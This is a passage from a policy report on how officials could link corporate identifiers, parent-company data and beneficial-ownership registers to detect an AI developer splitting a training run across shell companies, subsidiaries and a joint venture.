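Tax numbers are cheap and nearly every company has one, which is probably why Egan and Heim mentioned them for their American scheme. But they differ from country to country, and many tax authorities keep them confidential. Sometimes several companies share one number. In the UK, for example, a group of companies can register for value added tax under a single number, and a pool that treated that number as identifying one legal entity would falsely merge them.

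| Identifier | One per legal entity? | Survives a change of name? | Open data? | Where it exists | Cost to the company | Tied to a company register? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEI | Yes, with under 0.2% known duplicates | Yes | Yes | Worldwide, but only for those who applied | About $50–100 a year | Yes, for most records |
| National number with ISO 8000-116 prefix | Yes, if only the home register counts | Yes | Depends on the register | Wherever there is a register | Nothing extra | Yes |
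| EUID | Yes, though branches have their own | Yes | Basic details | EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway | Nothing extra | Yes |
| D-U-N-S | No, one per location | Yes | No | Worldwide | Usually free | Only loosely |
| US Unique Entity ID | Not always | Yes | Partly | Mainly organisations dealing with the US government | Free | Only loosely |
| Tax number | Not always | Yes | Rarely | Nearly everywhere, but separately in each country | Usually free | No |

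The LEI and the prefixed registration number do best. Every registered company already has a registration number, but officials may struggle to look it up abroad. An LEI is easy to look up, but companies often don't have one. A pool could use both, with providers recording the home registration number of every reportable customer and also requiring an LEI.

Neither the LEI nor company registration numbers are much help with customers that are not companies. ISO (2019) clarified in the second edition of the LEI standard that individuals acting in a business capacity can have an LEI. But someone who rents chips as a private person cannot have one, and would not be in a company register either.

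### Crosswalks between numbers

Countries would not all start with the same numbering system. Warms (2026) writes on GLEIF's blog that US federal agencies alone have used more than 50 incompatible systems for identifying entities. The usual remedy is a crosswalk, a table that matches companies' codes in one system to their codes in another.

An LEI record works as a crosswalk because it names the register where the company is listed and gives the company's registration number there. If country A files its reports by LEI and country B by registration number, an analyst can look up the LEI, find the registration number and search for it in B's reports. If country C files by tax number, the analyst can't link its reports to the others unless C's tax authority agrees to match tax numbers to LEIs or registration numbers.

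GLEIF also publishes free tables, listed on its *LEI Mapping* page, that link LEIs to codes issued by other organisations. The first, in 2018, covered the codes that banks use to send each other payments. GLEIF added a table for OpenCorporates, a company that collects data from business registers, in 2023 and one for Qichacha, a Chinese company-data firm, in April 2025. The Qichacha table could be quite useful for linking compute customers, because few Chinese LEIs are up to date and the table gives analysts a second place to look.

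How well such a table works depends on which identifier the LEI is matched to. GLEIF (2022) reported that more than 98% of LEIs had a link to a company number from S&P Global, a financial-data firm. GLEIF and OpenCorporates' *OpenCorporates ID to LEI Factsheet* (2024) reports that strict automatic matching on jurisdiction and company number succeeded for only about 1.2 million of 2.3 million LEIs. Some of the unmatched LEIs belonged to funds and other bodies that are not companies, and others belonged to companies in registers that OpenCorporates did not cover.

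The 98% figure is the share of companies with an LEI that also have an S&P number. The share of companies with an S&P number that also have an LEI could be lower. A crosswalk can only link companies that are in both systems, and a newly formed shell company may well be in neither.

The link between two codes is often missing, even where both codes exist. Tesseract Academy's *Forty-five days before the LEI becomes the US entity standard* (2026) describes a download of the SEC's whole register in August 2026, which had 981,355 entities and gave an LEI for 773 of them. Many more of these entities must have an LEI that the register doesn't record, since the United States has over 300,000 LEIs.

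An error in a crosswalk can do more damage than an error in a single report. If a provider mistypes a customer's number, only one purchase is affected, but a crosswalk row that pairs the wrong companies assigns every purchase under that number to the wrong customer, in every country that uses the table. A missing row causes the opposite error, a false split, which leaves one company's purchases under two numbers.

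The rows also need dates, since companies merge and re-register. The LEI data format, set out in GLEIF's *LEI-CDF Version 3.1*, includes the date a change to a legal entity took effect in its home jurisdiction. An analyst could use that date to tell whether a purchase came before or after a merger.

### Four valid codes for one developer

Even with perfect records and a perfect crosswalk, company numbers would not reveal Aster's run. Aster's four buyers are separate legal entities, so each would have its own LEI and registration number. The analyst would still see four unconnected purchases, and would now be certain, correctly, that they came from different companies. A hurried reader could wrongly conclude that those companies were four different developers.

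Lowmere Fourteen, the shell company, could easily get an LEI. It is in a company register, its name and number are genuine, and its registered address is the one on file. An issuer could mark the record "fully corroborated" without learning that the address belongs to a formation agent or that the company has no business of its own. The label covers only the basic facts about the legal entity, not who set the company up or who pays its cloud bills.

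## Linking subsidiaries to their parent company

The LEI system also records some of the links between companies. Since May 2017, issuers have asked each company that gets or renews an LEI who its parent companies are. GLEIF calls the answers Level 2 data, or "who owns whom", and the names and addresses Level 1 data. With good Level 2 data, officials could add up what a group's subsidiaries buy without asking the group. But only about 4% of the companies in the system have a link an analyst can follow, partly because of how the system defines a parent.

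### What counts as a parent

GLEIF's *ROC Policy on Level 2 Data* uses accounting rules to define parent companies. A company's ultimate parent is the highest-level legal entity that prepares consolidated financial statements, which treat a parent and its subsidiaries as one business. The direct parent is the lowest-level company whose consolidated accounts include the subsidiary. Suppose Aster Cloud Operations belongs to a regional holding company, which belongs to Aster's parent company. If both prepare consolidated accounts, the holding company is the direct parent and Aster's parent company is the ultimate parent.

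The holding company may not have to prepare consolidated accounts. Deloitte's *Appendix G — Comparison of U.S. GAAP and IFRS Accounting Standards* describes an exemption in the international rules for some unlisted companies in the middle of a group, if a company above them publishes consolidated accounts. Aster Cloud Operations would then report Aster's parent company as both its direct and its ultimate parent. This does no harm to a compute pool, because the group's total stays the same.

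Ownership tests, such as the one in the Affiliates Rule, measure shareholdings rather than control. Consolidation is closer to a control test, since companies generally have to consolidate the businesses they control. But the accounting rules have exceptions, and an individual who owns several companies does not prepare consolidated accounts for them.

The Regulatory Oversight Committee chose accounting rules because they apply to banks and other businesses alike, the American and international versions have become more similar, and outside auditors check how companies apply them. The committee accepted that the rules were written for a different purpose, to inform investors. *Taking the Next Step* (Wolf, 2016) quotes the committee's view that other forms of ownership and control "may be highly relevant in later phases". Only 420,000 entities had an LEI at the time, and the committee did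 not want extra costs to discourage others from getting one.

The later phases have not gone that far. ROC and GLEIF's *User Survey on Level 2 Data* lists accounting parents, investment funds and foreign branches as the relationships the system covers. This coverage is reasonable for financial regulators, who want to know which companies could cause each other to fail, but it is less useful for finding out who directs a training run.

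It is also not entirely clear which parents count. PRH's *LEI codes and parent entities*, guidance from the Finnish registration office, treats the parent's obligation to prepare consolidated accounts as crucial. GLEIF's summary requires only that the parent prepares them. Private American companies generally have no legal duty to publish accounts, though their investors and lenders often want consolidated ones. On the Finnish reading, a subsidiary might not have to name a parent that prepares consolidated accounts only because the parent's investors asked for them.

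### How a subsidiary reports its parent

Under *LEI Requirements*, instructions from the American mortgage registry MERS, a subsidiary reports its parent's LEI or, failing that, the parent's name, address and business register number. If it gives neither, it has to choose a reason. It reports separately on its direct parent and its ultimate parent.

The issuer then looks for public evidence, such as the list of subsidiaries in the parent's audited accounts or a regulatory filing. If there is none, it can use other sources.

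Automatic checks can detect contradictions. Manolova describes one that catches circular chains, in which two companies each claim the other as parent, and another that requires a company and its direct parent to give the same ultimate parent or the same reason for having none. Since November 2025, GLEIF has also checked whether the parent's legal form allows it to consolidate other companies. But these checks miss an owner that every company in a group leaves out, because the companies' answers agree.

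Because subsidiaries do the reporting, a subsidiary without an LEI does not appear. In mid-2026, about two-thirds of the companies that GLEIF counted as direct parents had only one subsidiary linked to them, so a large group can look like a pair of companies. GLEIF has tried to fill such gaps by using language models to extract lists of subsidiaries from annual reports. Manolova writes that the pilot found about as many subsidiaries as manual work did, and often found some that people had missed. A compute pool could do the same for its largest customers if their parents publish annual reports.

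### Reasons for naming no parent

GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* defines five reasons a company can give. The follow-up questions in the last column are suggestions for a compute pool, not part of the LEI system.

| Reason | When it applies | What officials could ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Natural persons | People control the company, with no consolidating company in between | Who are they, and what else do they own? |
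| No known person | Nobody is known to control it, for example because it has many small shareholders | Does any shareholder or funder have special rights? |
| Non-consolidating | Other legal entities control it but do not have to consolidate it | Which ones? |
| No LEI | The parent does not agree to get an LEI | What are its name and registration number? |
| Non-public | A law, a contract, a lack of consent or possible harm prevents publication | Can officials see the information in confidence? |

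In March 2022, "non-public" replaced five narrower reasons for not reporting a parent company. LEIReg's *Definitions of the reasons for opting out of reporting parent relationships* defines two of these as "legal obstacles", which meant that a law prevented disclosure, and "consent not obtained", which meant that the parent had refused consent or could not be reached. Fewer categories make the data easier to use, but the distinction would matter for a compute pool. Governments may have to negotiate an exception to a secrecy law, whereas a provider can turn away a customer whose parent refuses consent. The published format still has an optional field for citing the relevant law.

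A company can give "non-public" as its reason for not naming its parent and still get or renew its LEI. A pool could be stricter by accepting that reason for the public record but requiring the customer to tell officials who the parent is.

### Why the provisional identifiers were dropped

A company that answers "no LEI" has a parent, but the published record has no standard field for the parent's name. GLEIF's *Provisional Node Identifier (PNI) Code* (2016) proposed a provisional code for parents that a company had to report but that might not have an LEI. In the trial that followed, the system collected details about these parents and gave them codes, which only members of the oversight committee could see.

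According to A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee of the LEI Revises Policy on Level 2 Data*, the trial roughly doubled the information regulators had about parents. The committee still ended the trial because removing duplicates and fixing other errors would have cost more than the data were worth. It wanted to put the effort into collecting and checking the ordinary parent data instead.

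If one subsidiary enters its parent as "Aster Holdings Ltd" and another enters "Aster Holding Limited", the parent may get two codes, which is a false split. With an LEI, the parent has its own checked record that both subsidiaries can refer to.

The committee's decision made sense for a database of that size, but it is a weaker reason to reject provisional codes in a compute pool. Very few companies rent chips on the scale of Aster's purchases, so officials could check each parent by hand and could also require it to get an LEI.

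### How many companies name a parent

By the end of June 2026, about 3.23 million entities had answered both questions. GLEIF's percentages are rounded.

| Answer | Direct parent | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| Has a parent with an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| Has a parent without an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| Has no parent under the definition | 89% | 88% |
| Information is non-public | 3% | 4% |

Where a direct parent has an LEI, issuers have fully corroborated 51.2% of the links and partly corroborated 6.2%. The other 42.6% are based only on information the company supplied. The figures for ultimate parents are almost the same.

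The uncorroborated links are probably mostly right, since a company has little to gain from inventing a parent. A company has more reason to leave out a real parent, and the omission is harder to catch. An issuer can confirm a link by finding the subsidiary in the parent's accounts, but no list exists of companies without parents. GLEIF's corroboration figures cover only the links, so they would not reveal a false "no parent" among the 89%.

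In May 2026, GLEIF counted 3,115,052 records with "complete parent information", almost 94% of the total. But a record counts as complete even if the company names no parent, as long as it gives an acceptable reason. Only 138,210 records had a link to a parent, and that number includes branches linked to their head offices. The number of records with a link had grown by 2% since October 2025, while the number of LEIs had grown by about 7%, so the share with a link had fallen.

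Users seem fairly happy with the data. In a survey reported in GLEIF's *The AI & LEI Synergy*, 70% of respondents used Level 2 data and 85% rated its quality as good or very high. But they may have been rating only the links that exist, without considering the missing ones, and people who have given up on the data are less likely to answer a survey about it.

### What "no parent" means for Aster

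"No parent" means that no other legal entity includes the company in its consolidated accounts, so a company can give this answer without being independent. A family bakery, the company at the top of a multinational group and a shell company with a single owner can all give it. The downloadable data do show which reason the company gave.

Aster Cloud Operations, the subsidiary, would name Aster's parent company, so officials would learn that an AI developer is behind the purchase. But the group's total would remain 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, because none of the other three buyers names the same parent. The link would be more useful if Aster had bought the same compute through three subsidiaries, with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP each, because officials could then add up the purchases to find the total.

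The shell company Lowmere Fourteen would most likely answer "natural persons", because Aster's founder owns it personally. Aster's parent company would give the same answer, since she holds most of its shares. Neither answer includes her name, and an analyst can't treat the shared answer as a match, because many unrelated companies also belong to individuals.

Vantrel, the joint venture, would normally answer "non-consolidating", because two owners who share control equally usually each report their stake as an investment and don't consolidate the business. The record would then name neither Aster nor the partner. If a single clause in the private joint-venture agreement gave Aster the final say over Vantrel's work, Aster would probably have to consolidate it. Vantrel would then name Aster's parent company, so officials could see the connection, and the group's total would rise to 6.0.

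Kestrin, the reseller, would name its own parent if it has one, which says nothing about whom it was buying for.

### Where the definition fails and where it helps

Consolidation can miss companies that obviously belong together, but it can also find links that a count of shares would miss.

| Structure | Who owns more than half the shares? | Parent in the LEI system | Who has control? |
|---|---|---|---|
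| A founder owns several companies directly | The founder | None | The founder |
| An investment fund owns several companies outright | The fund | Usually none | The fund |
| A listed company controls another by contract | Whoever holds the shares | The listed company | The listed company |

Suppose a founder owns five companies, and each buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP for the same run. Together they buy 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but all five can truthfully answer "natural persons" when asked for their parent. They would have a common parent if she put a holding company above them and it prepared consolidated accounts, but she can choose not to set one up. Outside investors would probably object, because they usually want shares in one company that owns everything, so this arrangement best suits a founder who is spending her own money.

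When a fund owns a company, the missing parent link may be correct. Deloitte notes that investment entities generally do not consolidate the ordinary businesses they invest in. Leaving out the link avoids wrongly treating the fund's companies as one customer if they compete, but it hides their connection if the fund has told them to work on one model. More than 159,000 entities report fund relationships in the LEI system, but these connect funds to their managers or to other funds, not to the companies that the funds own.

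The definition works better when one company controls another by contract. American accounting rules have a separate model for variable interest entities, which are businesses whose voting shares may not show who controls them. Roughly, a company must consolidate such a business if it directs the activities that matter most to the business's results and has a significant share of the gains or losses. Several Chinese internet groups listed in New York use such entities because China restricts foreign ownership in their industry. Founders or employees hold the shares in the Chinese operating company, and the listed company controls it through contracts.

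If the operating company buys 6.0 and an ordinary subsidiary of the listed company buys 5.0, an ownership test treats them as separate customers. Under the LEI definition, both have the same ultimate parent, so their purchases total 11.0.

The same reasoning could even apply to Lowmere. If it exists only to rent chips for Aster, and Aster pays its bills and tells it what to do, an accountant might conclude that Aster's parent company has to consolidate Lowmere. Lowmere would then have to name that company as its parent, and its 2.5 would count toward the group's total. But American rules let private companies choose not to apply the variable-interest model to businesses under common control, and Lowmere and Aster's parent company have the same controlling owner. Auditors can also assess only the arrangements they know about.

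### Two Nvidia customers in California

A company's name and address can reveal little about its parent. For example, CBS News reported in *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (25 November 2026) that both companies have Chinese owners. C4ADS, a nonprofit in Washington, did the analysis for CBS.

*Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026) summarises a report's findings on two companies with Chinese parents. RiCloud AI, of San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings in Shenzhen. Aivres is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List, a US trade-restriction list. Since 2024, Aivres has exported about $3 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Southeast Asia.

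Aivres dropped the Inspur name after the United States blacklisted Chinese companies in the Inspur group in March 2023, according to *CBS* (2026), an account of the investigation in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Aivres itself is not on the list. Kommersant adds that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of any violation.

Both companies deal in hardware, so they might not appear in a pool of compute customers. But the same difficulty would arise with a similar customer, because its current name, address and country of registration would all look American.

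A previous-name field would have been enough to link Aivres to Inspur. The LEI format has a field for former legal names, so an official who searched those names for "Inspur" would find Aivres.

A former name can't link a subsidiary to a parent whose name it never shared, so officials would need the parent field to link RiCloud to Yuxing. Yuxing is listed in Hong Kong and has to publish consolidated accounts, so RiCloud should be able to report it as a parent if it applies for an LEI. But if Yuxing had no LEI, the public record might show only "no LEI" instead of Yuxing's name. An official would then have to look for RiCloud in Yuxing's annual report, which they would do only if they already suspected that Yuxing was the parent. This is a good reason to make large customers report the parent's name and registration number even when the parent has no LEI.

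The parent field would also have been the better one for Aivres, because a new name does not change who owns the company.

Deutscher reports that RiCloud agreed to lease $120 million worth of servers to a Taiwanese whiskey company whose profit last year was $609,000. Even with a complete record of both companies' parents, an official would still want to know what the whiskey company planned to do with the servers.

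### Group registers built by statisticians

Statistical offices have long faced a similar problem. A national office can see a multinational's companies in its own country and some of their links abroad, but usually not the rest of the group. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, combines these partial views in the EuroGroups Register. The register began as a pilot in 2006 and holds around 146,000 groups with almost 1.5 million legal entities.

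Eurostat says the register is meant to cover every multinational group with a business in the EU or EFTA countries, including groups based elsewhere. National offices send in data on companies and their links, and Eurostat adds data from a commercial supplier. The register gives each legal entity an identifier. It records who controls whom, so in principle it can include links that consolidated accounts leave out.

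National offices also match their own records to the register. In one project, Eurostat had countries link their business statistics to their national registers and to the EuroGroups Register. This is easier than matching cloud customers, because the offices that do the matching also supply much of the register. The match is probably weakest for parents outside Europe, because national offices cannot look these up in their own records and Eurostat has to rely more on the commercial data. A European compute pool would need those entries to recognise American and Chinese developers.

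Another problem is that Eurostat produces the register only once a year, and its *Quality report on European statistical business registers* (2026) evaluates data for 2022 and 2023. Although this is fine for economic statistics, Aster could set up a subsidiary, finish its run and close the subsidiary before it appeared in the register. EU law also generally restricts confidential data collected for statistics to statistical use, so officials could not simply search the register for a suspicious customer.

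The OECD and the UN Statistics Division maintain a more open register that uses public sources to list the subsidiaries of 500 of the world's largest multinationals. Officials could use it to check a purchase by a subsidiary of Microsoft or Alphabet. How well it matches national records will depend on what the parent publishes, because the local company register may include subsidiaries that the parent never mentions. A young developer like Aster is unlikely to be among the 500.

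A compute pool could still copy Eurostat's method. Each country would send the parent links recorded in its registers or known to its providers, and a central office would join them. If country A reported that Aster Cloud Operations belonged to a holding company in country B, and country B reported that the holding company belonged to Aster's parent company, the central office could connect all three. The pool would have to update these links much more often than once a year, and would need permission from the start to use them for enforcement.

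## Finding the people who own a shell company

Lowmere Fourteen, the shell company that buys 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Aster, has a valid company number and truthfully reports "natural persons" instead of a parent. To link it to Aster, officials need the name of its owner, who is Aster's founder. Many governments collect such names in beneficial-ownership registers, mostly to fight money laundering and tax evasion. Officials could search these registers for people who own more than one compute customer, but owners can avoid being listed in several ways.

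### Who counts as a beneficial owner

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards, covers companies in Recommendation 24. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* defines a beneficial owner as a natural person, not a company, who ultimately owns or controls a customer or for whom someone else carries out a transaction. A company can have several beneficial owners. Since March 2022, Recommendation 24 has required countries to keep a register of beneficial owners or give authorities another quick way to find them.

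Whoever collects the information, usually a bank or a registrar, first looks for people who own a large enough stake. If there are none, or if they may be acting for someone else, the collector looks for people who control the company by other means. If that also fails, the collector records a senior manager, which avoids an empty field but can mislead anyone who matches records. A formation agent's employee may be the only director of hundreds of shell companies, and a program that treated him as their owner would merge hundreds of customers into one. A compute pool would therefore have to record why each person is on file.

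"Large enough" usually means about a quarter of the shares. FATF lets countries choose their own threshold, up to 25%. In the UK, the threshold is more than 25% of the shares or votes, though people can also qualify through other kinds of control, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026). An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 sets the threshold at 25% or more. Four people with equal shares would therefore all qualify under the EU rule, but not under the UK's share threshold.

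Suppose four people each own 24% of a customer and a fifth owns the other 4%. Nobody reaches 25%, so the share test finds no beneficial owner. If one of the four buys out the fifth, she has 28% and becomes reportable. The other three remain unreported, although together they can outvote her with 72%. FATF says countries may add up the stakes of shareholders who work together, but a registrar first has to find out that they are working together.

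A lower threshold makes it harder, but not impossible, for owners to avoid disclosure by splitting their shares. Five equal shareholders can each stay below a 25% threshold, eleven below 10% and 21 below 5%. *FATF recommendation 24*, published by the campaign group Open Ownership, says the group's research shows that a 25% threshold can leave many relevant owners undisclosed. Lower thresholds mean more paperwork for millions of small businesses, which is a fair objection to using them in a national register but not to using them for a pool of very large customers.

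Chains of companies raise a different problem, because whether an owner is reportable can depend on whether her share is measured by profits or by votes. Suppose a woman owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of the customer. Her share of any profits is 60% of 40%, or 24%, which is just too small to report. But her 60% lets her decide how the holding company votes, so she controls 40% of the votes in the customer. In other chains, an owner's share of profits can be large enough to report when her share of votes is not.

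| Chain of ownership | Stake by multiplication | Votes if control passes up the chain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer | 24% | 40% |
| 40% of a holding company that owns 70% of the customer | 28% | None, without a majority of the holding company |
| 60% of Aster's parent company, which owns 50% of Vantrel | 30% | 50% |

For compute, voting rights matter more than rights to profits, since officials want to know who can direct a training run. But counting anyone with a large enough share of either takes little extra work, and the new EU regulation does roughly that. The UK also traces majority stakes up through chains of companies. If the holding company is itself British, though, the register usually lists that company, and the reader has to look up its owners separately.

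The result in the last row of the table helps a compute pool. Aster's parent company does not consolidate Vantrel, the joint venture, so the LEI system shows no link between them. A beneficial-ownership register should list Aster's founder as an owner of Vantrel, because anyone with a majority of a company that owns half of another has more than a quarter of the second by either method. She should also be listed as an owner of Aster Cloud Operations and Lowmere. If the registers had complete and truthful entries, officials could link every purchase except the one by Kestrin, the reseller, whose owners have no connection to Aster. The linked purchases would total 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

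### Nominees, trusts and control by other means

A nominee holds shares or a directorship in their own name but takes instructions from someone else, the nominator. Nominees are legal in many countries, and some clients use them for harmless reasons. Under the FATF rules, the beneficial owner is the person for whom the nominee ultimately acts, as Nevis FSRC's *Revisions to Recommendation 24 Part 4 Nominee Arrangements* (2024) explains for companies on that Caribbean island. If Aster's founder put Lowmere in her lawyer's name, a truthful entry would still name her, but if the lawyer didn't disclose the arrangement, the entry would name the lawyer and would not look unusual.

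The founder could also use several nominees. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) objected to a footnote in FATF's draft guidance suggesting that nominees with stakes below the reporting threshold need not follow any transparency or licensing rules. It pointed out that an owner can divide a holding among many nominees. This is surely right, since five employees with 20% each would keep the founder's name off a register with a 25% test.

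In a trust, one person (the settlor) hands property to another (the trustee), who has to manage it for the beneficiaries. The trustee is the legal owner, so if a trust held Lowmere's shares, the trustee's name would be on the share register. FATF has a separate Recommendation 25 for trusts, which has no percentage test. Under it, the people to identify are the settlor, the trustee, the beneficiaries and anyone else with effective control. The founder should therefore appear as the settlor, and her nieces may appear as beneficiaries. A professional trustee may also appear in hundreds of other records. Officials would have to distinguish between links through a settlor, a beneficiary and a trustee.

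FATF also lists ways to control a company without a large stake. A person may hold shares with extra votes, the power to appoint most of the senior managers, or a loan that converts into voting shares. An ordinary bank loan rarely counts. The investor who owns 20% of three AI companies and pays for all their compute would be a borderline case that depends on what her financing agreements let her demand. Some companies have no shares, so a share test can't apply to them. FATF notes that formation agents have marketed such companies as a way around disclosure rules.

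A person can also control a company through friendship or family ties. According to the guidance, these cases are harder to detect and will matter less in routine collection by a registry. This is a serious gap for a compute pool, because someone could direct a training run through a trusted friend without appearing in any company's papers.

### Unchecked entries in the UK register

The UK opened a public register of "persons with significant control" in 2016. For years, Companies House, the registrar, published what companies sent in without checking that the people listed were real. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House’s identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) notes that FATF's 2018 assessment of the UK highlighted the lack of verified information.

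Identity checks became compulsory on 18 November 2025. Directors must now prove who they are before forming a company, and new owners must do so within 14 days. They can use a government login or an authorised agent. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that after a year, about 90% of live companies had complied and the registrar had verified more than 12 million appointments. An appointment is a role in a company, and one person may hold several. The checks had also led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for owners.

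Salvador (2026) gives more exact figures for 11 November in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. On that date, 88.1% of companies had met the requirements, and another 11.4%, more than half a million companies, were on a route towards compliance or enforcement.

Owners seem to comply with identity checks less often than directors. *Companies House cracks down on ID non-compliance*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that the registrar singled out owners as a particular problem. It explains that someone who is both a director and an owner has to enter a personal code for each role, and many overlook the second one. This oversight probably accounts for most of the gap. But Spotlight on Corruption sensibly points out that most people on the register are honest, and that the hard part will be finding and punishing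 the few who are not. The last tenth of companies to comply may well account for a disproportionate share of the wrongdoing.

FATF separates verification of identity, which shows that a person is who they claim to be, from verification of status, which shows that they really own or control the company. The UK scheme mainly verifies identity, so a nominee for Lowmere could pass with a genuine passport.

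The personal code may be the most useful part of the scheme for matching. A person links the same code to each of their roles, so Companies House can tell that the owner of one company is a director of another, even if the two entries spell the name differently. If Lowmere and Aster's parent were both British and the founder had registered honestly, the code would connect them at once, but no other country uses it.

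### Closed registers in the EU

EU law used to require member states to open their ownership registers to the general public. On 22 November 2022, the EU Court of Justice struck down that requirement in two cases from Luxembourg because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands, among others, quickly closed their registers to the public.

Tokenization Policy's *What Is Beneficial Ownership* lists who can still access beneficial ownership registers: competent authorities, financial intelligence units, businesses with a legal duty to check their customers, and people with a legitimate interest. Under an EU package of rules adopted in 2024, journalists and campaign groups who work on money laundering can have such an interest. The same package sets the common 25% threshold and will connect the national registers through a central platform.

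The ruling was about public access, so it should not prevent a law that gives a small group of officials access for a defined purpose. Legislators would still have to pass that law. For now, officials who look for split training runs could not count on access because they are not investigating money laundering, and neither could cloud companies, because these rules do not require them to check customers. Officials from outside the EU would also need an agreement with a member state.

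### The American exemption

The United States built a national ownership register and then gave up most of it. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and reporting began in January 2024. An interim rule exempted American companies in March 2025. On 11 August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) that the exemption is permanent and that FinCEN will delete what Americans had already reported. The final rule took effect three days later, when it was published in the Federal Register, according to *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues (2026).

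According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026), only some companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report their owners. These companies can leave out owners who are US persons. If Aster's founder were American, FinCEN would not receive her name whether Lowmere were a Delaware company or a foreign company registered in Delaware.

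Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) suggests that the rules for domestic companies may change again. The Act is still in force, so a later administration could write a new rule, though it would have to collect the deleted data again. Until then, a pool will have to ask American customers who owns them. China has collected beneficial-owner filings since November 2024 but does not publish them.

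### Owners who never appear

Even where the law covers a company and officials can read the register, the owner may be missing from it. Since 2022, the UK has required overseas companies that own British property to declare their beneficial owners in a separate register. Researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick found in 2023 that essential information about the owners was missing or hidden from the public for about 70% of the properties these companies held. Trusts were a major reason. In *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, the UK government promises to make this register more transparent as part of the next reforms.

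Luxembourg has a similar problem with investment funds. In 2021, while its ownership register was still public, journalists and campaigners analysed it, and Transparency International found that roughly four in five private investment funds had declared no beneficial owner. Some of those funds probably broke no rule, because a fund with many investors may have nobody who holds more than 25%. Either way, the register fails to show who is behind the same fund-owned compute customers that often have no parent in the LEI system.

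FATF's 2022 review of its country assessments found that about half of 120 countries had adequate laws on company ownership, but only 9% were effective at keeping criminals from misusing companies. FATF made those assessments under the older, weaker version of Recommendation 24, so some countries have improved their laws since. The gap between these figures is more worrying than either one, because a pool would depend on what registers actually contain.

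### Buying a shell company by email

Most people who want a shell company pay a formation agent, also called a corporate service provider, to set it up. International standards expect the agent to check who the client is. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents do this by sending more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 providers in 182 countries, asking for an untraceable company.

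*Global Shell Games* (2014), a post by Sharman on the Global Anticorruption Blog, describes emails sent under 21 fictitious identities, some with obvious "red flags". The supposed customers ranged from low-risk businesspeople to apparent money launderers, corrupt officials and financiers of terrorism. A provider that followed the standards would have asked for certified identity documents.

Of the providers that replied, 48% did not ask for the proper identification that the standard requires. About a quarter of all respondents asked for something weaker, such as an uncertified copy of a passport, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all.

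The researchers also varied the wording at random, so that a difference in replies would reflect the email and not the kind of firm that received it. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) uses data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries that received emails mentioning international law, penalties or norms of proper behaviour, or none of these. In the original report, reminding providers of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, but offering to pay extra made them less likely to ask for documents.

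AJPS's *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014), a summary on the website of the *American Journal of Political Science*, reports that firms in tax havens obeyed the rules significantly more often than firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. One likely reason is that OECD countries had pressured the havens for years. American states did not require anyone to collect owners' names, so a provider there could fall short of the international standard without breaking local law. A pool that gave extra scrutiny only to customers from well-known havens would overlook customers from the countries where firms complied less often.

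Averages also understate how easy it is to find a lax provider, since a customer can keep trying others. If 22% of providers who reply ask for nothing, a customer who approaches providers at random needs between four and five replies on average to find one. After ten replies, the chance of having found at least one is 1 − 0.78^10, or about 92%.

The experiment has several limits. The researchers asked for companies but did not buy them, so a provider that did not request identity documents in its first email might have done so before taking payment. Many firms never answered, which may have been a polite refusal. Even when a provider asks for documents, a client can send a nominee's passport. The first round dates from 2011–12, before most ownership registers existed, so officials should read the 48% as a result from that period. Findley, Haberly and colleagues (2022) describe a second round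 in 2020–21, which brought the total to over 12,000 requests and lets them compare providers' behaviour with changes in the rules.

Getting a shell company is also only the first step. Lowmere needs about 14 million hours on H100 chips at half their rated speed, which costs $28 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The bank that sends the money will usually have its own duty to ask who owns the account. The experiment shows that an anonymous company was easy to get, but spending $28 million through one without anybody learning the owner's name is probably a good deal harder.

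### Matching people without a worldwide number

Once officials have the owners' names, they still have to work out which names belong to the same person. People have no equivalent of the LEI, and someone who only owns shares would not normally qualify for an LEI. Identity numbers and tax numbers both differ from country to country, and some countries have no general identity number. Passport numbers usually change at renewal, and a person with two nationalities can have two passports.

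Registers therefore identify owners mostly by description. FATF says countries may need a person's full name, nationality and date of birth to identify them. It lists passport and tax numbers, place of birth and home address as useful for confirming the match.

An exact date of birth is very useful for telling apart people who share a name. Suppose 2,000 people in the pooled registers share one common name and their births fall evenly over 60 years. There are about 21,900 possible birth dates, so each person would share theirs with about 0.09 of the others on average. A match on both name and date is therefore decent evidence that two records refer to the same person. But the public UK register gives only the month and year of birth. With 720 possible months, each person would share theirs with nearly three others of the same name, and a match would be very weak evidence. A compute pool would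 need the full dates, which registrars do not publish.

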